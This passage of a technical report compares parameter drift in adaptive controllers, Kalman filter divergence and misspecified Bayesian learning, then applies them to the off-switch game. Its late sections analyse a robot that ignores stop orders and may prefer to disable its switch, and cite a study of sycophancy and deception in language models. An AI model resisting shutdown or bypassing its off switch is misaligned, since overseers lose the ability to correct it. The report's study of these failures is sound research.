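Other repairs change the adaptation law rather than the command. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare drift to wind-up, a familiar fault in ordinary controllers that integrate an error. If the error never reaches zero, the integral grows without limit. Most of these repairs stop or weaken the integration.

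The simplest Rohrs run is a good place to compare them. The controller has to hold the output at zero against a constant disturbance of 3. The settled error e is 3/(1 + 2K), where K is the controller's feedback strength. K grows at the rate e², and the loop becomes unstable when K passes 17. The results below follow from these formulas and do not come from any of the papers.

| Repair | Rule for K | Result, starting from K = 0.65 |
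|---|---|---|
| None | dK/dt = e² | K passes 17 after about 800 seconds |
| Dead zone of 0.5 | The same, but K stops when e is within ±0.5 | K stops at 2.5 with an error of 0.5 |
| Projection with a limit of 10 | The same, but K cannot pass 10 | K stops at 10 with an error of 0.14 |
| Leakage at a rate of 0.01 | dK/dt = e² − 0.01·K | K settles near 5.8 with an error of 0.24 |
| Adaptation at a tenth of the speed | dK/dt = 0.1·e² | K passes 17 after about 8,000 seconds |

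A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain it. To set its width, the designer needs an upper limit on the disturbance. Sanei and French (2004) point out in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control* that the controller generally stops improving once the error is inside the zone, even if the disturbance later disappears. A narrow zone, however, can stop adaptation too late. In the Rohrs example, a zone of 0.05 would not stop it until K reached 29.5, long after the loop had become unstable. To choose a safe width, the designer therefore has to know something about the hidden dynamics as well as the disturbance. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) proposes a related remedy, ending adaptation based on performance.

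Projection limits the gains themselves. When a gain reaches the limit, the adaptive law blocks any change that would push it further. The limit has to be wide enough to include the correct gains, so the designer needs to know roughly how large they could be. Unlike a dead zone, projection lets the error go to zero if there is no disturbance. But even a tiny disturbance can push the gains to the limit, so they have to be safe there.

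Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues (2011), in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, proved that projection keeps every signal bounded for a limited class of unmodeled dynamics, whatever state the plant starts in. Their proof covers linear plants whose states the controller can measure. The wider the designer sets the limits on the gains, the less unmodeled dynamics the proof allows. When the unmodeled dynamics are a time delay, the proof essentially requires a plant that is stable without any control. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates explicit limits for first-order plants and demonstrates them on the Rohrs counterexample.

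These calculations require facts about the hidden dynamics that an engineer may not have. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) found in experiments that projection prevented drift, but that there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the limit.

Sanei and French compared dead zones and projection on a nonlinear plant with one unknown parameter. They scored each controller by its worst case, adding the largest values of the output, the control signal and the control signal's rate of change. The dead zone does better if the designer greatly overestimates how large the unknown parameter could be. Projection does better if the designer greatly overestimates the disturbance and the parameter is uncertain enough. In both cases the other design can be worse by any factor. The choice depends on whether the designer knows the limit on the parameter or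 the limit on the disturbance more accurately.

Leakage, also called sigma-modification, does not require either limit to be known in advance. It continually pulls the gains back towards zero, or towards a best guess, at a rate σ. Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign*, proposed it for plants with fast hidden dynamics. They proved that all signals stay bounded if the hidden dynamics are fast enough, σ is in a suitable range, and the system does not start too far from its target.

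The drawback of leakage is an error that remains even when the model is perfect. If K grows at the rate γe² − σK, it can settle only where e = √(σK/γ), which is zero only if K is zero. An unstable plant needs a positive K, so some error remains. Ioannou and Kokotovic acknowledge this trade-off and note that the error grows with the square root of σ. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) adds that the guaranteed limit on the error is proportional to the unknown parameter, so the designer can't calculate it beforehand. In one of Nguyen's simulations, leakage at a rate of 0.2 left the output at 1.28 when the command was 1.

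Leakage can also fail whatever the value of σ. Ioannou and Kokotovic simulated an unstable plant with a hidden part that responded in about 0.05 seconds. A command of 3·sin(10t) caused instability without leakage and with σ at 0.02 and 0.06, but not at 0.08. When they slowed the hidden part to 0.08 seconds and used a gentler command, 3·sin(2t), the output grew without limit for every positive σ. A larger initial error had the same effect. A designer who knows nothing about the hidden part therefore can't set σ safely.

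Slow adaptation prevents instability only if the input is also varied. The averaging theorem guarantees stability below some speed of adaptation if the input is persistently exciting and mostly at frequencies where the model is good. Without such an input, slowing the adaptation only delays the failure, as the last row of the table shows. A slow controller also takes longer to respond when the plant changes.

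However, as adaptation gets faster, the time delay that a standard adaptive controller can tolerate shrinks to zero. In an example by Nguyen, a delay of 0.002 seconds made such a controller unstable. A modified adaptive law could tolerate about 0.28 seconds, but its output settled at 1.5 when the command was 1. Nguyen concludes that robust adaptive control generally gives up exact tracking in return for stability.

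### Changing controllers safely

A model that fits all the data can still make a controller perform badly. Anderson argues that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. Anderson's example is two plants that respond almost identically in open loop (without feedback) but behave very differently under feedback with a gain of 100.

The Rohrs plant has the same property, because its hidden factor barely affects slow signals in open loop. At K = 100, the first-order model predicts that the loop will settle in about 0.02 seconds, but the real loop oscillates, with the oscillation doubling in size roughly every 0.09 seconds. Data from a quiet, low-gain loop would hardly distinguish the model from the plant. An adaptive controller could therefore fit the model accurately, calculate a high gain from it and destabilise the plant in one step.

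One response is to change the controller a little, collect new data and then decide whether to go further. Another is multiple model adaptive control, in which the designer prepares several models of the plant and a controller for each. In the version that Annaswamy and Fradkov describe, the system switches to the model whose predictions have the smallest error and then fine-tunes it. This lets the system adapt quickly when the plant changes suddenly. However, having the smallest error does not guarantee that the switch is safe, because two models can predict equally well under the present controller and make different predictions under the next one.

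Safe switching therefore changes controllers only after checking that the new one would keep the loop stable for every plant consistent with the data so far. The designer has to supply a set of models that covers the real plant, or at least a limit on how wrong the best model could be. The drawback is that the system may keep a mediocre controller because it can't yet establish that a better one is safe.

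### The record in practice

Engineers used adaptive controllers before the theory was settled. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, Åström's 1983 survey already mentioned a commercial adaptive controller, NOVATUNE, made by the Swedish company ASEA. They list later applications in ship autopilots, cement mills, paper machines, chemical reactors, glass furnaces and aircraft such as the X-36, an experimental tailless jet. Adaptive controllers are useful in these settings because plants age and drift, so a controller tuned only once gradually becomes wrong.

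This record counts against the claim that instability is very likely in any practical use. It is weaker evidence about the algorithms exactly as published, because a list of successes does not show how many installations failed or how many relied on limits, dead zones or a backup controller. Annaswamy and Fradkov also report that industry has adopted adaptive control more slowly than model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the plant. They suggest that few applications need tuning in real time and that adaptive controllers are complex to implement.

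The best-known failure is the loss of the X-15-3, which crashed on its sixty-fifth flight. Nguyen writes that unstable adaptive control contributed to the loss of an X-15 and caused great concern about whether the technology was viable, although he dates the instability to the early 1960s and the accident happened in 1967. The later simulation by Dydek and colleagues makes it plausible that the autopilot contributed to the crash.

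But the accident is poor evidence for either side of the later dispute. The MH-96 did not use the kind of adaptation law that Rohrs and colleagues criticised. In the simulation, a control surface abruptly lost most of its effect, which is a different problem from a small disturbance slowly pushing the gains past a fixed limit. The crash does show that years of good flights and favourable pilot reports are weak evidence of how an adaptive controller will behave in untested conditions.

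### Drift without known bounds

Rohrs and colleagues were right about the algorithms as published, since every repair changes the law, the input or the choice of controller. But they were wrong to rule out the whole class as a serious alternative, since modest changes stabilise even their own plant. Anderson and Åström explained the failures better, because the gain of the adaptation alone does not predict which inputs cause them. The problem remains, however, because the repairs depend on facts from outside the algorithm, such as the size of the disturbance, the range of the correct gains or the speed of the hidden dynamics, and much of the appeal of adaptive control was that it seemed to need little advance knowledge.

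Recent work has reduced what the designer needs to know. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, describe a method called deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, which requires no limits on the disturbance or on the unknown parameters. It adjusts a single number z by the rule

dz/dt = Γ·exp(−z)·max(V − ε, 0),

where V measures how far the plant is from its target, ε is the level of error the designer will accept and Γ sets the speed. The controller responds more strongly as z rises. Because z rises only while V is above ε, and more slowly the larger it gets, it stops drifting once the response is strong enough to suppress the disturbance. Karafyllis and Krstic prove that z always approaches a finite value and that V eventually falls to ε or below, however large the disturbance is, so long as it is bounded.

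The new controller was compared with a conventional adaptive controller on a simulated plant with a disturbance of 2·sin(t). The conventional controller's parameters drifted without leakage, and with a leakage rate of 0.2 it failed to bring the plant close to its target. The new controller avoided both problems and used less control effort. This is a single example with one leakage rate, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the comparison.

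The theorem still assumes that the designer knows the form of the plant's equations and the direction each input acts in. The inputs must also be able to cancel the disturbance directly, with no hidden actuator in between. *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (2026) extends the method to another class of plants. However, if the plant has a hidden lag like the one in the Rohrs plant, raising the gain can't achieve every level of accuracy. Holding the error to 0.05 against a disturbance of 3 requires K to be at least 29.5, but the loop is unstable when K is above 17, so no rule for adjusting K can keep the error that small and the loop stable.

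## Bayesian estimators that stop listening to their measurements

An adaptive controller keeps one running value for each gain and doesn't track how uncertain that value is. Rohrs and colleagues found that these gains can grow without limit. A Kalman filter does track uncertainty, but when its model is wrong it can fail in the opposite way, with its gain shrinking until new measurements barely change its estimate.

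### The Kalman filter as Bayesian updating

A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a technical report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists missile tracking and spacecraft orbits among its early uses. In the simplest case, the filter's belief is a bell curve with mean m and variance P, and each measurement y is the true value plus noise of variance R. Bayes' rule then gives a new bell curve with

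mean m + K·(y − m) and variance (1 − K)·P, where K = P/(P + R).

K is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the difference between each measurement and its predicted value that the filter adds to its estimate. When the estimate is uncertain, P is large and the filter moves the estimate most of the way to the new measurement, but when P is small, the estimate hardly moves. Before the next measurement, the filter uses its model to predict how the quantity will change, and adds Q to P to allow for process noise, the changes that the model cannot predict.

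If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, no other estimator has a smaller average squared error. But the formulas for K and P don't include the measurements y, so an engineer could calculate every gain and every reported uncertainty before the first measurement arrives. The reported uncertainty therefore comes from the model and stays the same however inaccurate the predictions are.

### How the filter diverges

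The following example is original to this report. A filter assumes that a quantity is constant (Q = 0), starts with a very large initial variance, and takes measurements with noise of variance 1. Its gain is then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so its estimate is the average of all the measurements so far.

Suppose the quantity actually rises by 0.1 at every step. After 100 steps it has reached 10, but the average of its past values is 5.05, so the estimate lags by about 5. The filter's calculated standard deviation is 0.1, so the error is about fifty standard deviations. After 1,000 steps the lag is about 50 and the calculated standard deviation has fallen to 0.03.

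The usual remedy is to assume some process noise even if the designer believes there is none. This stops P from shrinking to zero, so the gain settles at a positive value and old measurements gradually lose their influence.

| Assumed process noise Q | Gain after 100 steps | Lag | Reported standard deviation | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 0.10 | 4.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
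| 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The last column is the root-mean-square error, which combines the lag with the random error from the measurements. A process noise of 0.01 stops the lag from growing, but the estimate is hardly better than the latest measurement alone, which has a typical error of 1. The best value for this rise is about 0.11, because at higher values the filter follows the measurement noise too closely. To pick 0.11 in advance, the designer would have to know roughly how fast the quantity would rise, which the model left out.

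Engineers call this failure divergence. It is "true" divergence if the error grows without limit, as in the first row, and "apparent" divergence if the error settles well above the level the filter reports, as in the second. *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) demonstrates both with a simple one-variable system and works through a case in orbital navigation. It shows that adding process noise sometimes cures the problem, but not always. In the example above, it would not cure it if each rise were larger than the last by a fixed amount, because any fixed Q leads to a fixed gain, and the lag would then grow with the size of the rises.

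Not every modelling error causes true divergence. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, allowed for errors in both the assumed dynamics and noise, and derived conditions under which the actual error stays bounded.

The failure is easy to detect from outside the filter. At step 100, the measurement exceeds the prediction by about 5 on average, while the model implies a typical gap of about 1. Every step provides evidence that the model is wrong, but the basic filter has no rule for using it. An engineer can add one, such as raising Q when the gaps are too large, or can have the filter estimate the rate of rise too.

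### An optimal controller with almost no margin for error

A filter's estimates often go to a controller. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the designer minimises a weighted average of squared errors and squared control effort. The optimal controller has two parts that the designer can calculate separately, a Kalman filter and a set of feedback gains applied to the filter's estimates as if they were exact.

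When the controller can measure every state of the plant and needs no filter, the optimal gains guarantee that the loop stays stable with up to 60 degrees of extra phase lag, or with actuators only half as effective as the model assumes. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans extended this guarantee to plants with many inputs in 1977. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no such guarantee exists once a filter is in the loop.

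Doyle's counterexample has two states, of which the controller measures only one:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v.

Here u is the control, w is a disturbance of intensity σ that pushes both states, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The design assumes that the actuator's effectiveness m is exactly 1. It minimises the average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q calls for tighter control. The optimal feedback multiplies both state estimates by f, and the optimal filter corrects both estimates by d times the measurement surprise, where

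f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Doyle then let the real m differ from 1. The loop can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, so the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 1 percent more effective than the model assumes, or 8 percent less effective. Larger values of q and σ shrink the stable range toward zero. Even with the smallest values, the actuator can be no more than 6.25 percent more effective than assumed before the loop becomes unstable.

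The controller in this example doesn't learn and its model is almost perfect, so the problem is how heavily the design relies on that model. The filter predicts the effect of every command assuming m = 1, and when f and d are large, the loop amplifies even a small error in those predictions.

The result also complicates the remedy for divergence. In Doyle's example, increasing the process noise σ makes the loop more fragile. Doyle remarked that engineers had often treated more process noise and a smaller penalty on control effort as informal ways to make a design less sensitive. But he also suggested that the right kind of fictitious noise might restore robustness, and this proved correct. If the filter's model assumes very large noise that enters only where the control does, the loop regains nearly all the tolerance it would have with both states measured. The added uncertainty has to resemble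 the error that the design needs to survive. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design, as their predecessors did.

### Where beliefs go when the truth is missing

The filter's lag is an instance of a general result in statistics. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what happens to a Bayesian's beliefs when none of the hypotheses is true. Under certain conditions, the beliefs end up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth, where the distance of a hypothesis θ is its Kullback–Leibler divergence,

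KL(θ) = E[log(q(Y)/q_θ(Y))].

Here q(Y) is the true probability of an observation, q_θ(Y) is its probability under the hypothesis, and the average is over real observations. The divergence is zero only if the two probabilities are equal for every observation.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, sketch the proof. Each independent observation adds a term to the log odds between two hypotheses. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches the difference between the hypotheses' divergences. The odds against the more distant hypothesis therefore grow exponentially with the number of observations, and the prior affects only the starting odds. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

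In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a coin is fair but the learner considers only four probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The learner's belief concentrates on 0.6. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds for 0.6 over 0.3 have grown about 800-fold.

Whether 0.6 is close enough depends on the decision. To extend the example, suppose somebody offers the learner a bet on each toss that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.2 on tails. At a probability of 0.6 the bet is worth 0.12, so the learner accepts, but with a fair coin it loses 0.1 per toss on average. More tosses only make the learner more confident that the bet is good. The divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the observations and does not include the payoffs from acting on it. The robot in the car sale has the same problem, since its prior contains only utilities of +10 and +2, and +2 is the closer of the two to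 the truth.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner's beliefs may never settle. This happens if the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads for the same fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. That lead is a random walk, which wanders arbitrarily far in both directions and returns to zero infinitely often. After 10,000 tosses its average size is about 80, which corresponds to odds of around 10³⁸ to 1. The learner will therefore be almost certain of one wrong answer for long periods, then eventually become almost certain of the other.

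### Giving the evidence less weight

Berk's theorem concerns long-run behavior, which a learner with a wrong model may take a very long time to reach. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this with linear regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In their main experiment, an outcome depends on four predictors plus noise, and the learner chooses among models with up to 50 or 100 predictors. The learner's only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere. About half of the data points have no noise, because every predictor and the outcome are exactly zero.

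These points lie exactly on the correct regression line and should be harmless, but the posterior favoured models with many needless predictors, which predicted badly and understated their errors. The model with the right four predictors is the closest to the truth and makes the best predictions. Standard Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. It worked very well when Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise level the same for every point.

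Their explanation is that a mixture of models can behave unlike any model in it. The complicated models all agree at the noiseless points and disagree elsewhere, so their average gives precise predictions at the noiseless points and vague ones elsewhere. This imitates the uneven noise, which no single model can represent. Bayes' rule favors this mixture because it weights models by the probability they give to the observations, even though the average prediction gets worse.

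Grünwald and van Ommen propose raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary updating, while η = 0 means the data have no effect. For each candidate η, the SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order and scores how well a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior predicts the next point, averaged over all possible draws. It then selects the η with the best total score. Scoring individual hypotheses removes the advantage of the mixture. In a simpler experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. Across the main experiments, it did far better than standard Bayesian inference when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. Ordinary Bayesian methods for choosing η did not work because they selected values close to 1.

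The evidence comes from simulations that Grünwald and van Ommen call "evilly chosen", and they leave open how often real data cause the problem. Their remedy is meant only to reach the best hypothesis in the model sooner, so it would not help the gambler with the fair coin, whose best hypothesis is a bad guide.

A lower learning rate would not fix the diverging filter either. With noise of known variance, raising the likelihood to the power η is the same as assuming a noise variance of 1/η instead of 1. Because the filter assumes the quantity is constant, it would still average all its measurements and lag by 5 after 100 steps. At η = 0.4, its reported standard deviation would rise from 0.1 to 0.16. A lower learning rate weakens all the evidence equally, but tracking a changing quantity requires giving new measurements more weight than old ones, as process noise does.

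### Learners whose actions shape their data

The learner's beliefs don't affect the coin or the regression data, but a controller or a household robot acts on its beliefs, and its actions affect what it observes next. Economists have studied this loop in people and firms with wrong models. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gives an early example, in which a monopolist's price never settles.

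Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a numerical version. The monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Actual sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values, α = 42 and β = 4, are both outside these ranges.

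Data collected at either price make the other look more profitable. If the monopolist always charges 2, the values that best fit the data are α = 40 and β = 3. These values predict sales of 10 and earnings of 100 at a price of 10, so the monopolist raises the price. If the monopolist always charges 10, the best-fitting values predict earnings of between about 54 and 60 at a price of 2, compared with 20 now, so the monopolist lowers the price again.

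The only stable pattern is for the monopolist to charge the high price one time in 36. At that frequency, the best-fitting values are α = 40 and β = 10/3, and both prices appear to earn 66.7. If the high price becomes rarer, the data make it attractive again. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, proved that in some of Nyarko's examples the frequency of each action converges even though the actions do not, and found other cases in which even the frequency keeps changing. The cycling here lowers average earnings only from 68 to 66.7. As in bursting, the learner's occasional mistakes supply the data that temporarily correct it.

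Esponda and Pouzo call a pattern of behaviour a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data the behaviour produces. They prove that behaviour can converge only to such an equilibrium, but whether it converges depends on the problem. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) identified a class of wrong models under which beliefs converge. According to *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026), earlier work found that a patient learner's beliefs may fail to converge where a short-sighted learner's would. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes cycles that can persist even under a correct model, and cites a 2026 result in which a penalty on complex models removed the cycles from an earlier theory.

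A learner that settles down can do worse than one that cycles. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, output is (ability + effort) × θ plus noise, and the learner has to estimate θ, the return to effort, while overestimating their own ability. Suppose the true ability is 1, the assumed ability is 3, the true θ is 2, and the cost of effort is half its square. The best effort is then 2. If the learner starts with the correct estimate of θ and makes that effort, average output is 6, but their model predicts 10 and can explain the shortfall only by a lower θ, namely 1.2. The learner therefore cuts effort to 1.2, which lowers the best-fitting θ further, and the process ends with both at 1. Updating has then replaced a correct estimate of θ with a wrong one and halved the learner's effort, but a test would detect no error because predicted and actual average output are both 4.

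Trying every action does not necessarily help. Esponda and Pouzo also describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each student's successive scores are independent, so a score above average tends to be followed by a lower one, and a score below average by a higher one, whatever the instructor does. An instructor who ignores this regression to the mean attributes the changes to the feedback. If the instructor praises every above-average score and criticises the rest, criticism appears to raise the next score by 0.8 standard deviations and praise appears to lower it by as much. The instructor uses both about equally often and so has plenty of data on each. Only a reluctance to criticise good work limits the instructor's use of criticism, and as that reluctance approaches zero, the instructor ends up criticising everyone.

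## Whether the two failures have the same structure

Some researchers want AI alignment to borrow from control theory, though mostly for reasons unrelated to off switches. Their informal argument is about feedback. For example, no one can aim a spacecraft precisely enough at launch to reach Mars, so mission controllers make small corrections on the way. These researchers expect a machine's values to need repeated measurement and correction too, especially if the machine keeps learning after release. The comparison is imperfect because people may not know what they would want in unfamiliar circumstances, while mission controllers know where Mars is.

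Perrier (2025) makes a more formal case in *Out of Control*. Perrier objects that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and proposes sorting safety measures into ten layers, from computer hardware up to government regulation, and using control theory to describe them all. One worked example treats a network's weights as the state of a linear plant and a safety score as its output. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, an optimal controller adjusts them, and Perrier describes the pair as jointly optimal. The pair is optimal only if the linear model is right, and Doyle's counterexample shows that such a design may tolerate very little error. The filter also cannot detect changes in the weights that don't affect the score. Perrier's main argument mentions corrigibility only in a list of existing research topics.

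*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes training on human feedback in similar terms. The language model is the plant, and a reward model supplies the signal that steers it. In both works, people control the AI system. The off-switch game reverses these roles, because the robot has to estimate something about the person and choose its own response.

Eslami and Yu (2026) come closer in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. They study AI agents that retune controllers, switch between them and revise their own objectives while running, and find that stability depends on how adaptation, switching and delay interact. Their model represents a person's instruction as the intended signal plus an ambiguity term. They set that term to zero and leave it for future work, although it is the term that matters most for a robot with a wrong human model.

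### What corresponds to what

None of these works compares a robot that wrongly ignores orders with an adaptive controller that becomes unstable. The table below compares them and adds the Kalman filter as a third case.

| | Off-switch robot | Adaptive controller | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | What the person wants | The plant's parameters | A changing quantity |
| Evidence | Orders | Tracking error | Noisy measurements |
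| Assumption | How orders depend on wishes | The form of the plant's equations | How the quantity changes and how noisy the measurements are |
| Guarantee if the assumption holds | Proposing is never worse, if the person is rational | Signals stay bounded and the tracking error vanishes | Smallest average squared error |
| Typical omission | A harmful outcome, or a systematic human mistake | Actuator lag or a disturbance | A steady rise |
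| Failure | Orders stop changing the action | Gains grow until the loop oscillates | Measurements stop changing the estimate |

Such a table proves little by itself, since almost any two systems that learn have unknowns, evidence and assumptions. The comparison is useful only if it also helps predict how each failure develops and what could stop it.

### Whether more data can correct the error

The simplified car sale is worth +10 or −10, and the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e. The robot asks before selling only if it thinks it is more likely than the owner to be wrong. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that the sale is good, so it puts its own chance of error at 10 percent. If it knows that the owner errs 5 percent of the time, it defers at once.

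Now suppose the robot wrongly believes that the owner errs 40 percent of the time. It then has no reason to ask, but the owner can still say "stop", and the robot treats each stop order as independent evidence about the same kind of sale. Each order multiplies the odds that the sale is good by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 6, 4, 2.67, 1.78 and then 1.19. The robot defers when its own chance of error exceeds 40 percent, which means odds below 1.5, and that happens only after the fifth order.

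The number of stop orders needed rises steeply as the robot's opinion of the owner gets worse. The robot needs 10 if it believes the owner errs 45 percent of the time and 54 if it believes 49 percent. At 50 percent, no number is enough. An overconfident prior does much less damage if the robot's model of the owner is sound. A robot that knows the owner errs 5 percent of the time needs only two stop orders if it starts 99.9 percent sure that the sale is good, and four if it initially puts the chance of a bad sale at one in a million.

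It cannot correct a prior that contains only +10 and +2. Under that prior the action is never harmful, so the robot never defers to an owner it considers fallible.

Like the AI, adaptive controllers and Kalman filters can correct a wrong value within their model but can fail when the model cannot represent the true situation. That situation is a harmful sale for the AI, an actuator lag for the controller and a steady rise for the filter.

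### Whether the unknowns can be separated

A more flexible robot could try to learn the owner's error rate along with the value of the sales. Suppose the owner stops 95 percent of them. Either the sales are bad and the owner is right 95 percent of the time, or the sales are good and the owner is wrong 95 percent of the time. Both explanations give every sequence of answers the same probability, so the robot cannot tell which is true by observing more answers. If it started 90 percent sure that the sales were good and thought these two kinds of owner equally likely, it will stay 90 percent sure. It will conclude that the sales are probably bad only if it started out believing that an owner who is usually right was more than nine times as likely as one who is usually wrong.

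Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Some planner can produce any given behaviour from any given reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. If the robot has only the person's behaviour to go on, then whatever the robot does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function compatible with that behaviour.

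Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, preferring the simplest, also fails. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and happens to act this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and a third is that they want the opposite and always choose the worst option. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is probably much more complicated, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

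This resembles the plant in Anderson's account of bursting, where a constant input reveals only the ratio b/c, except that an engineer can separate b from c by varying the input. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has no further input to try. The nearest equivalent in the roll example is the sign of b, which the designer has to know in advance. But an engineer can find even that sign by moving the ailerons and seeing which way the aircraft rolls, whereas the robot can't test the owner's reliability from the owner's orders.

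The robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, such as the belief that people are right more often than wrong. They point out that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so people must already share assumptions of this kind. Alternatively, the robot can watch its owner do a task whose goal it already knows, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend for estimating noise. The known goal adds information that behaviour alone lacks, but this helps only if the owner makes similar mistakes on tasks whose goals the robot doesn't know.

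Other ambiguities matter less or can be fixed. Strong preferences with noisy choices can produce the same behaviour as weaker preferences with less noisy choices, but a robot that only ranks actions need not tell them apart. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, warns of a more harmful ambiguity. When a model omits part of the traveller's situation, the traveller's beliefs or constraints can be mistaken for preferences in the inferred reward. If the model omits weight limits, for example, a lorry driver who avoids a bridge because of its limit would appear to dislike bridges.

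The block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac has an ambiguity that better input does remove. They prove that a robot's belief in the true goal can hit a ceiling when the person's action would also be best for another goal. Suppose k actions are best for the true goal, m are best for the other, and every action in the smaller set also belongs to the larger. If the robot starts with probability b on the true goal, then even a perfectly rational person can raise it only to

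m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

In the block game k is 1 and m is 2, so a starting belief of 25 percent can rise to only 40 percent, and the robot builds the wrong shape. A deliberate signal removes this limit if the robot recognises it as deliberate, much as persistent excitation lets a controller separate its unknown parameters. But the robot then relies on another assumption about the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work criticised such robots as sensitive to this assumption, and reply that the robots still respond more to what people do.

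People also change. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who makes poor choices at first and improves with practice. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring what the person wants, and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Engineers built adaptive controllers for plants that change, but a changing owner is harder to track because the robot never observes the owner's skill separately from the owner's wishes.

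### Whether the failure produces new information

An unstable controller produces a great deal of data. In bursting, the wide swings in the output push the gains back towards safe values. In the Rohrs runs, the oscillation did not restore stability, because the algorithm kept raising its gains, but an engineer watching the output would know something was wrong and could use the oscillation's frequency to help identify the dynamics missing from the model.

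A robot that bypasses its switch may never produce the data that would correct its belief. In the car sale, the five stop orders reach the robot only because the owner can interrupt without being asked. If the owner can answer only when the robot proposes a sale, a robot that believes e = 0.4 never receives those orders. The correct hypothesis is among those it considers, and enough answers would lead it there, but its policy prevents it from getting them.

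*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk–Nash equilibrium to this kind of trap in AI systems. It calls a set of actions self-justifying if each action in it is the best response to some belief that fits the data those actions produce. Selling without asking meets this definition when the robot learns nothing from a sale about whether the owner minded. An identical robot that had begun by asking would learn that the sales were bad and stop proposing them. Two robots with the same model and owner can therefore end up behaving in opposite ways because of how they started.

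Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six families of language models and report that safe behaviour occurred only in narrow regions of the settings they varied, with sharp boundaries. They studied sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and deception, but not shutdown. Their results show that the theory can describe a model's behaviour, but not that the model holds the beliefs the theory attributes to it.

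In a real household the robot might learn from other sources, such as the owner's complaint about the missing car. That could correct its belief, but it could also weaken its reason to keep the switch. As *The Veto Variable* notes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

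### Whether an error signal exists outside the model

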